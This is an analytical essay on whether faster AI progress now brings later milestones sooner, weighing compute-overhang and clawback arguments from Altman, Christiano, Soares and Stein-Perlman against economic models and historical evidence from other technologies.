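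One reader explained the idea in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum thread about the essay. If work on AGI stopped for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI could probably run on a small cluster of computers, or even a laptop. Developers would then have plenty of spare computing power to improve it.

This is a form of clawback in which the slower progress comes after AGI. For example, AGI built in 2030 might take four years to lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), while AGI built in 2035 might take only two. Getting AGI five years sooner would then bring superintelligence three years sooner, in 2034 instead of 2037, so the retained share would be 0.6.

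Another reader argued that an early start could still leave a large overhang, because if AGI arrived within a few years, companies would have plenty of room to spend more on compute. The same reader distinguished two ways in which AGI could take ten years. Researchers might work steadily until they succeed, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Developers who work steadily can use new chips as they arrive, but after a stop they would begin with ten years of chip improvements that they had not yet used. Altman's argument is therefore strongest against a long pause in AI research during which chip makers carry on, since no overhang would build up if the chip makers paused too.

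OpenAI's later conduct gave readers reasons to question the argument. One pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper described delaying the model's release to reduce acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for getting to AGI soon. After Altman began raising money for chip manufacturing, another asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would want to increase the supply of chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* is about that tension. Its author later added, in the comments on a forum copy, that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

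Altman could answer that new chips don't create an overhang if developers use them fully as soon as they arrive. But the deals are evidence against the idea that compute grows independently of AI progress. If success in AI leads companies to order far more chips, an early start may not leave compute any scarcer when AGI arrives. The deals also suggest that spending had more room to grow than Christiano's examples might imply.

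### Is the regained time worth more?

If slower progress later offsets half of a speed-up now, the speed-up breaks even when late time is worth twice as much as early time. Christiano thought late time might be worth more than that. He estimated that most safety work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, when researchers could study failures in systems much more like the dangerous ones. For policy, he thought an extra day in 2023 was much better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

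He thinks AI's contribution to research doesn't change the result. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a month near the end contains twice as much safety work. But developers also advance twice as fast, so the work they no longer have to do would have taken only half as many months.

Christiano still leaned against faster progress in 2023. He guessed that it had stopped being beneficial around GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change around GPT-2. In July he said that society was now investing much more in understanding and adapting to AI, so time had become more valuable. He also expected AI to scale up by another factor of 100,000 distressingly quickly anyway. He admitted that he might later conclude that faster progress in 2023 had been good.

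A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* proposed a stricter test, under which closing an overhang is obviously good only if the gap would almost certainly close at some point anyway and closing it early has no effect on capabilities after that point. This means that nobody invests sooner because of an impressive demonstration, and nobody gains new insights from having longer to use the better systems. The overhang also can't be the only thing preventing AGI. The commenter's extreme example of a case that would pass is a button that instantly does half of all the remaining research, followed by a pause just long enough to cancel the gain, so that the retained share is 0.

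Shah objected that an action can have some bad effects and still be worth taking, and the commenter retreated to the weaker claim that the harm from lost time usually far outweighs the benefits of closing an overhang. The break-even calculation supports Shah's logic, since recovering a quarter of the lost time is enough if late time is worth four times as much as early time. But the commenter was right to single out the case where an overhang is the only thing preventing AGI. Closing it would then bring AGI immediately, with no slower period beforehand in which to recover the lost time.

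In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, had given a reason to doubt that the last years before AGI are so valuable. He imagined that aligning an AGI, or getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, speeding it up by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the speed-up gets all 900 of the other person-years done.

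In an imagined conversation, an AI developer tells Soares that far more researchers and money will be available once dangerous AI is close. Soares answers that many researchers can't replace a few people who spend years rethinking the basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation to find a better approach, but he expected at most a handful of years between the first crude AGI and the end of the time available.

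In Soares's model, a late year is worth no more than an early one to people working on the pieces that take 25 years. Clawback still helps them. If a later slowdown reverses half of the two-year speed-up, AGI is 25 years away instead of 24, which gives them just enough time. The original 26 years would have been safer.

Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim and complained that Soares had given no real evidence or argument for it. A reader of *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that its examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering projects are easier to divide up, citing the speed of wartime technological progress. Another reader replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle.

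Christiano took Soares to believe that work on AI capabilities, unlike work on alignment, is easy to divide among many people. If that is right, clawback is larger, because a big workforce arriving later could quickly do whatever earlier researchers had left undone. But the regained time is also less useful for safety, because extra alignment researchers couldn't speed up the slowest parts of their work.

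## Why might faster progress now mean faster progress later?

Christiano's complaint that nobody had laid out the case for momentum was largely fair. Its parts are scattered, and the handiest list of them is in Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), a discussion of what would happen if a government capped the size of training runs and the cap later disappeared. AI companies might jump to where they would have been without the cap, or they might resume from where they had stopped, at the old rate. Stein-Perlman expected something in between, partly because AI progress affects its own inputs.

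He wrote that better AI may speed up research directly. It also brings in revenue, and the promise of still better AI attracts investment. It helps companies hire and keep researchers, and draws more people into work on powerful systems. Chatbot users also supply data for training the next one. But he acknowledged that frightening capabilities could put people off building such systems, or lead governments and companies to prevent it. He judged that the feedbacks were positive on balance, and that this made a full catch-up after a pause "even less realistic".

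Feedbacks that are positive on balance create momentum only if they raise the retained share of a gain above 1. Suppose a quarter of a discovery's gain would have lasted without these feedbacks, and three quarters lasts with them. They have tripled its lasting effect, but the retained share is still below 1. For the share to exceed 1, AI that is a year ahead has to bring chips, money or staff forward by more than a year. Christiano thought it obvious that they would move by less. Stein-Perlman didn't estimate the size of any of his feedbacks, so his list doesn't settle that disagreement.

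### Revenue that buys more chips

Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips. Its AI's capability is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, and its revenue doubles each time capability quadruples. Normally, software efficiency and the number of chips both double every year. Then a discovery makes the software four times as efficient overnight, which puts the AI's capability a year ahead. Software efficiency continues to double every year after that.

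Revenue doubles at once, so the company buys chips twice as fast, and the extra chips raise revenue again. If the company starts with 1 unit of chips, it has 9 units after two years instead of 4, and 49 after four years instead of 16.

| Milestone originally due in | Time gained |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months |
| 2 years | 15 months |
| 5 years | 21 months |
| 8 years | 23 months |

The gain approaches 24 months, a retained share of 2, without any further discovery. More generally, let e be the percentage by which chip purchases rise when capability rises by 1%, and let f be the fraction of software's head start, counted in doublings, that lasts. If e is below 1, the eventual result is

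retained share = f / (1 − e)

Momentum requires e + f to be more than 1. In the example, e is 0.5 and f is 1, so the sum is 1.5. If a shortage of chips delays the next software improvements until half the head start is gone, f falls to 0.5, the sum falls to 1, and the gain remains one year.

Real companies could easily fall short of this. Competition may force them to pass the benefits of better AI to customers as lower prices, so revenue barely rises. If chip factories are already full, extra spending may raise chip prices instead of buying more chips. Either effect would reduce e.

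Anyone who expects exciting software to speed up AI permanently should expect less from an early delivery of chips than Christiano, who guessed that gains in compute grow. If the company receives four times as many chips instead of better software, its revenue only doubles. Its stock of chips therefore grows half as fast as usual at first, and the whole gain must eventually disappear, because clawback averages zero across all inputs.

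### Money that arrives before revenue

Faster progress now can lead investors to fund AI in advance of the capabilities they would otherwise have waited for. If funding instead depends only on AI's current capability level, a year's gain in capability brings funding forward by a year, and later progress comes at most a year sooner. For a larger effect, investors have to overreact. For example, if AI makes a year of progress in one month, investors who extrapolate from that month may order chips now that they would otherwise have ordered three years later.

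Investors may also notice their mistake and cut back. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which the gain can last even after they do. Data centres do work that people would otherwise do, so as they spread, more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. Owners save more as they grow richer, and their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it worthwhile to keep a larger stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle with either a little AI capital or a lot.

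The stock of capital is steady when the yearly payout from a unit of capital equals the yearly cost of holding it:

d(K) = q × [δ + ρ / (1 + θqK)]

K is the amount of capital, d(K) is the payout per unit, and q is the price of a unit at which investment exactly replaces what wears out. δ is the rate of wear, ρ is the owners' impatience to spend, and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth. As K rises, the cost on the right-hand side falls. The payout normally falls too, but it stays flat while AI is spreading, because new data centres supply more labour for ordinary machines and buildings to work with. The cost can then drop below the payout, and more capital pays for itself until AI runs into limits on power, data or organisations' ability to absorb it.

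An economy that starts with little AI capital, and prices it correctly, stays where it is. To reach the other state, investors have to believe for a while that AI capital earns more than it does, which Caballero represents with an extra term x:

perceived return = actual return + x

The belief raises the price of capital, which speeds up building. Investors gradually lower x as results disappoint. If they have built enough by then, prices fall but the economy still reaches the high-capital state. If they lower x too soon, the economy slides back. The richer economy can afford to replace the boom's capital as it wears out, so the short life of AI chips is not a decisive objection. Caballero opens with Keynes's 1931 view that the investment of 1925 to 1929, including the ill-judged parts, had added as much to the world's wealth as any other ten or twenty years.

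The momentum argument depends on a temporary push that has lasting effects and that nobody was going to supply later, and the model contains one. But that push is a mistake about returns, so a new AI method would provide it only by making investors too hopeful. K also measures capital, and nothing in the model speeds up AI research, so a larger capital stock brings later milestones closer only if developers use it to speed up AI research. Caballero's numerical example is illustrative, so we can't use it to judge how near the real economy is to the crossing point.

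### Rivals, recruits and the growth rate

Economists distinguish innovations that raise the level of output from innovations that raise its growth rate. A better motor might add 5% to a factory's output, which then grows at the same rate as before. A better research method might make every later improvement come sooner. A single advance that permanently raised the growth rate would be enough to make faster progress now lead to faster progress later.

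Faster progress now could speed up later progress by creating rivals. A successful product may alarm another company into building its own AI, as ChatGPT is often said to have alarmed Google. If the competition makes progress 20% faster and would otherwise never have begun, a milestone five years away arrives ten months early, and one ten years away arrives twenty months early. If the rival would have joined a year later anyway, the gain stops growing at two months. Rivals may also publish less, which slows down everybody who relied on their papers.

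Much the same is true of recruits. A biologist who moves into AI after seeing an impressive chatbot, and who would otherwise have stayed in biology, adds to the pace of AI progress for the rest of their career. If they would have moved a year later anyway, the field gains only one extra year of their work.

Christiano doubted that either kind of excitement could produce a proportionate response. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could and were running short of computing power, investment and trained scientists, so each additional enthusiast would achieve less than the one before. This is a good argument about enthusiasts who bring none of these resources, but it is weaker for investors and chip makers, who supply some of them.

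Even a permanent improvement in research may eventually leave the field only a fixed number of years ahead, with progress no faster than before. In Charles Jones's equation, ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Suppose a tool doubles every researcher's output, the number of researchers doubles every five years for outside reasons, and nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Progress is at first twice as fast as usual, then slows as the field reaches the harder ideas sooner. The field ends up five years ahead, because the tool has the same effect as having the workforce of five years later. This is still a lot of momentum, but the lead grows only until it reaches five years.

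### What developers learn by building

A chatbot launched a year early starts collecting data a year early. Stein-Perlman mentions data on ordinary language, how people use chatbots, and what keeps them engaged. If the number of users grows as it would have after a later launch, the company's data collection stays one year ahead. The lead would grow only if the early launch attracted users whom no later product would have attracted, or supplied data whose absence was delaying everything else.

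Stein-Perlman also gave experience as a reason for doubting that companies could simply catch up. He wrote that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done a run of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he did not know how much better. He suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, money alone could not have replaced what developers learned from the models in between.

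This is a strong argument against clawback, since a developer who has to take the steps in order can't make up for lost time by skipping some. But it gives little support to momentum, because a company that is one training run ahead of schedule will normally still be only one run ahead after the next.

Stein-Perlman adds that some better algorithms become available, or worth using, only in larger models, so buying chips early can also bring software progress forward. An early gain in computing power would then lead to further gains, while developers couldn't build on an early gain in software until they had more chips. He also distinguishes training models from releasing them. A company that stops releasing models loses revenue and user data but can still learn from training, so a ban on releases would cut off only some of the feedback loops.

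The most familiar way for faster progress now to speed up later progress is through AI tools for research. If the usefulness of these tools depends only on the general level of AI capability, an advance that puts progress one month ahead makes later progress arrive one month earlier, and the lead doesn't grow, however steeply the tools accelerate progress. The lead can grow if an advance helps research more than it raises measured capability. For example, better coding might add one month to a broad measure of capability but give AI researchers tools they would otherwise have had six months later. The initial one-month lead would then grow. An advance in image generation might also add a month on that measure but give researchers nothing useful for their work, and its lead would tend to shrink as the rest of the field moved on.

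### Early successes that choose the direction

Besides speeding up the field, early successes may set its direction. Conjecture claimed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 committed the field to large, general language models. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the company accepted that large general systems may be easier to work on, but added that science often fails to take the best route. It thought symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules, was another possible path.

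If this is right, a modest early advance can bring a later milestone forward by many years. Suppose the field would reach some milestone in ten years with language models, but in twenty on the path it would otherwise have followed. A model that leads the field to switch to language models brings the milestone forward by ten years, even if it seemed only a year ahead of its competitors. But if someone else would have made the same demonstration three years later, the gain is at most three years. And if the other path would have been faster, the early success delays the milestone.

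Christiano tends to think that fundamentals matter more than chance. Part of his evidence is the history of chain-of-thought prompting. He says that people discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. It did not spread further at the time because few people had access to the model and the technique did not yet work very well. Given this history, it is hard to believe that researchers would have gone long without the technique. The history is weaker evidence that GPT-3 itself would have been built soon anyway, since the discoveries came after somebody had decided to build it.

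He also complains more generally that people who worry about acceleration attribute such large effects to new ideas, new recruits, media attention and popular products that together these would explain far more than 100% of the variance in the pace of progress. There is more room for separate influences than this may suggest, however, because variances add up and effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent influences that each move a milestone by a month, some forwards and some back, typically move it by about ten months in total, so an event can matter without being decisive.

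Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI with the World Wide Web, and the comparison also favours fundamentals over momentum. The web spread fast in the 1990s because homes and offices already had telephone lines and computers, many with modems. Chip manufacturing was likewise an enormous industry before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On this reading, AI took off after ChatGPT because the inputs it needed were already available. Progress would look like momentum while the supply of those inputs lasted, and then it would slow.

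### When success slows the field down

Stein-Perlman himself listed alarm as a feedback that works against the others. Christiano thought clear information about what AI can do would affect governments and AI companies' own safety policies more than investment, because the people driving progress already know what it can do. If he is right, a startling system could strengthen regulation more than it speeds up research.

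However, regulation takes back time only if a sudden advance provokes stricter rules than a gradual one would have. If a government always meant to act when AI reached a certain level, then AI that gets there a year early meets the same rules a year early and stays a year ahead. A sudden advance could also face fewer rules than a gradual one, if companies pass the dangerous level before the government has any ready.

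Governments and companies slowed AI progress in the 1970s, and again from the late 1980s, by cutting funding after AI systems fell short of what their promoters had promised. Researchers call these periods AI winters. *Understanding the AI Bubble*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how something similar could happen now, although its author doesn't expect it. Investors might put too much money into one part of the industry, such as the infrastructure for training models. If that part collapsed, they might abandon the rest of AI, including sound businesses. A contributor to the forum thread *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* thought a lack of money would then delay the training of new models. Forecasts that rely on ever larger training runs would have to be pushed back the most.

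A bust can more than cancel an early gain. For example, a discovery might save a month and set off a boom that makes progress 10% faster for two years. The boom saves about another 2.4 months, for a total of 3.4. If disappointment then makes progress 20% slower than normal for two years, the field loses 4.8 months. Later milestones arrive about six weeks later than they would have without the discovery, so the retained share is below zero. The data centres and trained staff left over from the boom would recover some of that time if someone could still afford to use them.

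## What happened when other technologies were sped up or held back?

Solar panels, aircraft and computer chips have much longer records than modern AI. Wars, bans and lucky inventions have sometimes sped technologies up or held them back, and the later progress of those technologies gives some idea of how much of an early gain or loss lasts.

### Progress after a pause

According to the overhang argument, if a war or a ban halts work on a technology while its inputs keep improving, the technology will grow very fast once work resumes, until it catches up to where it would have been. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, late 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases of this. He used the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled. He searched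 several hundred graphs for a steady trend, a pause and then a quick return to the trend. He counted a case only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after an interruption. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. A driver broke it in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them. A jet-powered car took the record that year, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It then stalled again without quite having returned to its pre-war trend.

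This is weak evidence about AI. The most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger suspects that somebody would have tried a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more. Record-breaking cars also account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the pause in records did not slow engine development.

The graph of optical fibre capacity looks most like the prediction, with a pause and then a return to trend, although nobody had held the technology back. Most new generations of cable needed one big change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger jump. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, slowing as each design neared its limits and speeding up when physicists found a better one. Heninger excluded both cases because the delays came from the technology itself.

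Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing generally improved during those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so its cost might have dropped suddenly once the ban ended. He couldn't find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, although changed habits or the Depression could have hidden one.

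He answered "No" to the question in his title. Many of the graphs showed pauses followed by growth at the old rate or a slower one. Growth at the old rate preserves the whole delay (a retained share of 1), and slower growth lengthens it (a share above 1).

However, Heninger doesn't say how many of the pauses had outside causes, so the land speed record could be one case of catch-up out of two such pauses or one out of fifty. He was also looking for a full return to trend (a retained share of 0). A technology that slowly recovered half of the lost time would not have stood out on a graph.

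### Would AI catch up after a ban?

Heninger speculated that examples are lacking partly because governments find it easier to pass a regulation than to repeal one, so temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to other restrictions. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the following year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Even if Heninger is right, we learn little from this about what would happen if a ban on AI did end.

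Heninger's other explanations bear more directly on the pace of progress after a ban. A ban makes a technology look less promising to investors and students. Investors may come back quickly when it ends, but people who have built careers elsewhere take longer. A ban may also slow progress in the technology's inputs. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs, so chip makers would have less reason to improve them. Heninger concluded that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to catch up.

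A reader of AI Impacts' blog thought AI might differ from the many technologies whose progress depends on research on the technology itself, which stops during a ban. Progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

The strength of this objection depends on who stops. If one company pauses, its rivals keep buying chips, and it can use the better ones when it returns. AI developers that have paused or fallen behind are therefore a more direct test. Under a worldwide ban, chip makers would lose many customers but still sell to others, so some overhang would build up, though less than if today's chip trends continued.

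Heninger and his readers also disagreed about nuclear power. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter rules could cut construction costs to a tenth, roughly their 1960s level. Heninger calculated that reactors would become about a million times cheaper if they caught up with their old trend. He took the supporters' much smaller estimate as a sign that people don't expect overhangs in other fields. But his trend was based on only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and he accepted that costs would probably not have followed it for long.

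One reader thought nuclear power was a good example of an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built. If regulators treated nuclear power like other sources of electricity, the reader expected the industry to grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and then faster, without fully catching up to where it would have been. The retained share of the delay would then start near 1, or even above it, and later fall without reaching 0. Nobody can check this while the rules remain in force.

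Another reader suggested warships, because the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships between the wars and the United States then built ships very quickly. Heninger found something like an overhang in the figures for the American navy, but not in those for most of the other powers. He then learned that some of the figures were wrong by a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mostly on whether its country expects a war, so even accurate figures might have been poor evidence about technology.

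### When a technology gets ahead of its trend

Under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an AI Impacts researcher described an unpublished test of advances rather than pauses. The apparent result was that a large advance leaves the later percentage rate of progress unchanged. This supports bring-forward and counts against momentum, which would make the next advances larger or bring them sooner.

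The researcher's account seems contradictory, though. The researcher first says the group "did not find evidence" that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the previous one. In the next sentence, which begins "In other words", the researcher concludes that a large advance makes no difference to later progress. The most likely explanation is a slip in the first sentence, since the conclusion makes sense if the group found no evidence of dependence. The researcher called the work "super preliminary", and nobody outside the group can check what it found without the data.

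Even good data might not reveal a moderate clawback. Suppose a discovery provides a year's worth of progress at once, and a milestone that was five years away then arrives in four and a half years instead of four. The remaining four years' worth of progress took four and a half years, so progress was about 11% slower than usual. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and a slowdown of that size would reduce the fall to about 9%. But the yearly change typically differs from its average by about 15 percentage points, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Researchers would need more than a hundred similar episodes to detect a one-point slowdown against that much variation.

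Farmer and Lafond tested a larger difference, between shocks that last and shocks that disappear at once. They compared two models of how a technology's cost changes:

- fixed trend: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ
- random walk: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the usual yearly change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper, and eₜ and nₜ are unpredictable shocks. Under the fixed trend, a shock affects only that year's cost. Under the random walk, each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost, so an unexpected drop in one year leaves the technology permanently cheaper than it would have been.

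Farmer and Lafond tested the two models on past data from 53 improving technologies, including transistors, plastics, beer and DNA sequencing. They used six years of costs at a time to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. They report that the random walk forecasts more accurately than the fixed trend on average, especially over short periods. Its errors grew over time roughly as expected, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been.

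They could account for the larger errors by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

In this model, a shock of size v changes the cost by v in the first year and by a further θv in the second, so its lasting effect is 1 + θ times its first effect. Farmer and Lafond got a θ of 0.63 by choosing the value that best reproduced the forecast errors, and 0.25 by averaging the estimates for individual technologies. They could firmly reject a θ of zero. The correlation between one year's change and the next is θ/(1 + θ²), which is about 0.45 for the first estimate and 0.24 for the second.

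Applied to a shock that initially puts a technology a year ahead, these models give very different retained shares:

| Model | Lead in the first year | Lead in later years | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 12 months | 0 months | 0 |
| Random walk, θ = 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Random walk, θ = 0.25 | 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 |
| Random walk, θ = 0.63 | 12 months | 20 months | 1.63 |

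The last two rows are weaker evidence of momentum than they appear, because many of the figures are averages over a whole year, and averaging can make a lead seem to grow. If a manufacturer halves its costs in July, that year's average shows only part of the fall, and the next year's average shows all of it. Farmer and Lafond mention this problem. Averaging a pure random walk over each year produces a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes, which is enough to explain the smaller estimate without any momentum.

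Averaging alone can't explain a θ of 0.63. But Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the size of the forecast errors, and the errors may be large for another reason, such as differences between technologies that a single θ can't capture. For the computing technologies in the data, the separate estimates are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for memory chips and −0.15 for hard disks, which imply retained shares between about 0.85 and 1.2. Estimates from such short records are unreliable, but these show no sign of strong momentum in computing.

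The forecasts also don't rule out a technology slowly losing its lead. Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's trend from only five yearly changes. In a simple random walk, four fifths of the expected squared error 20 years ahead then comes from misestimating the trend, and one fifth from accumulated shocks. The results are strong evidence against a technology returning to its old trend within a year or two, but much weaker evidence about whether it loses half of its lead over ten years.

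These results are also hard to apply to AI because a shock in these data is anything that moves the cost unexpectedly, including a recession or a change in raw material prices, and most such shocks aren't discoveries. If AI resembles the other technologies, the best guess from this evidence is a retained share of about 1, with more uncertainty after ten years than after two.

### Does extra demand bring progress forward?

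Unit costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described the pattern in 1936, holds that each doubling of the total number of units made lowers the cost by about the same percentage. If so, anyone who wants cheaper solar panels can get them sooner by buying a lot of panels now. But in peacetime it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost comes from experience, because lower costs also attract buyers, and total output usually grows so smoothly that its effect looks the same as the effect of time passing.

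Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American arms production in the Second World War to separate the effect of production experience from that of time. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because the armed forces needed weapons, not because weapons had become cheap. Production then levelled off and fell, so experience no longer grew in step with time. For example, Ford's monthly output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

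They described the cost of a product with an equation that William Nordhaus, an economist, had used:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Z is experience, measured as the total units made so far, and b is its effect on cost. The number a is the rate at which cost would fall over time if experience stayed constant. They then estimated how much of the fall in costs came from experience and how much from time.

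| Data | Share from time | Share from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 67% |
| Cost per unit: 523 military products | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices: branches of the War Department | 54% | 46% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise puts the two "in roughly similar proportions". In the contract data, however, the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, although the figures are too imprecise to rule out the original estimate. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bombers in Seattle found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, which suggests that the rate of production mattered more there than the total produced. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their larger set of products.

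The share attributed to time may also include some effects of the war. In one estimate, labour per unit fell by about 29% a year independently of experience with the product, which seems far too fast for ordinary background progress. Military research was growing quickly, and manufacturers were installing new machinery. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, so they couldn't isolate the effect of research. If the war paid for some of this progress, demand had a larger effect than the table shows.

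So demand can speed up progress, but the gain may not last. Suppose a product's total output doubles every year, and half of the fall in its cost comes from experience and half from time. Manufacturers have made 100 units when a government buys 100 more, which they deliver at once. Their experience is now a year ahead of where it would have been, so costs are six months ahead. Three years later, they would have made 800 units without the order, and with it they have made 900. The lead in costs has shrunk from six months to about one, a retained share of roughly one sixth.

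Lower costs may bring in new customers, whose orders add more experience. Nordhaus's model allows for this with a second equation:

Q = D₀ × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Q is the number of units sold per year, and D₀ sets its starting level. Sales rise by ε% when the cost falls by 1%, and would grow at a rate of d anyway. Combining the two equations shows that a small lead from a one-off order shrinks at a rate of aε + d, so it lasts in full only if nothing outside the industry is lowering costs or raising demand. Momentum would need something the model leaves out, such as a factory that would otherwise never have existed.

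AI companies also learn by building and running models, and an investment boom lets them do more of both. If AI spending would have grown quickly anyway, the experience from one early burst soon becomes a small part of the total. The comparison with wartime factories is imperfect, though, because those factories mostly made large numbers of the same designs, while AI companies constantly change theirs. A better training method may help with the next model more than a cheaper way to build one aircraft helps with the next design.

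### More researchers for each doubling

Computer chips are the best-known example of steady progress and the one closest to AI. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the falling output of each researcher. In the semiconductor industry, that output fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

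Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries, products and firms. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further supporting evidence. Böeing and Hünermund later applied the method outside the United States, and the blog Nintil cites their study as a sign that the problem isn't only American.

Some economists object to the word "harder" in the paper's title. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, points out that chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did and unsurprisingly takes more people. The writer sees no reason to treat exponential growth as normal. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't affect the retained share, which depends on why the workforce grew.

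If the chip industry's workforce grew eighteenfold for reasons unrelated to better chips, a year gained in the early 1970s would have saved only about 20 days later, because the larger workforce could have done the same work in that time. If duplicated work made the pace rise only with the square root of the number of researchers, the saving would have been about twelve weeks. If the size of the workforce depended only on how good chips already were, the industry would have stayed a full year ahead.

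Chips must fall somewhere in between, because sales of better chips paid for research, but the economy and the supply of engineers were also growing. Bloom and colleagues' figures show how much research grew but not what paid for it, so they are consistent with a large clawback or with none.

The chip figures suggest that if early gains in chips were later lost, they were lost slowly. Returns to chip research fell by 6.8% a year. At that rate, an early gain would take about ten years to halve, and about 70% of it would remain after five years, even if none of the growth in research was caused by progress in chips. AI could lose its gains much faster. If research effort in AI doubled every year for reasons other than AI's own progress, an early gain would halve in a year, assuming no duplicated work. Whether returns to AI research are falling as they did for chips is a separate question, but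 rapid growth in staff and computing power makes it more important to know how much of that growth AI's own success has caused.

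## Did the money drawn in since ChatGPT make computing power grow faster?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly became the most successful AI product up to then. If AI's success speeds up later progress by bringing in money for more chips, we should see signs of it in the years since.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in early 2023 that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. He thought people had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

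Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought the total typically varied by about half from year to year, and that the success of products explained half of that variation. He therefore attributed $50 billion to $125 billion to the success of all AI products, and 8% to 20% of that amount to ChatGPT.

Ten billion dollars is only 2% to 5% of such a large total, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought it one to four weeks closer overall, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected much of ChatGPT's money to go to work aimed directly at AGI, and counted each dollar as three to five ordinary ones. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer.

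The total they used now looks too high. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment of every kind in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in that spending in 2025 at about 70%, so the 2024 figure was around $240 billion, and the companies' spending on AI in 2023 must have been much smaller. Another participant in the 2023 exchange guessed $50 billion for the major companies together.

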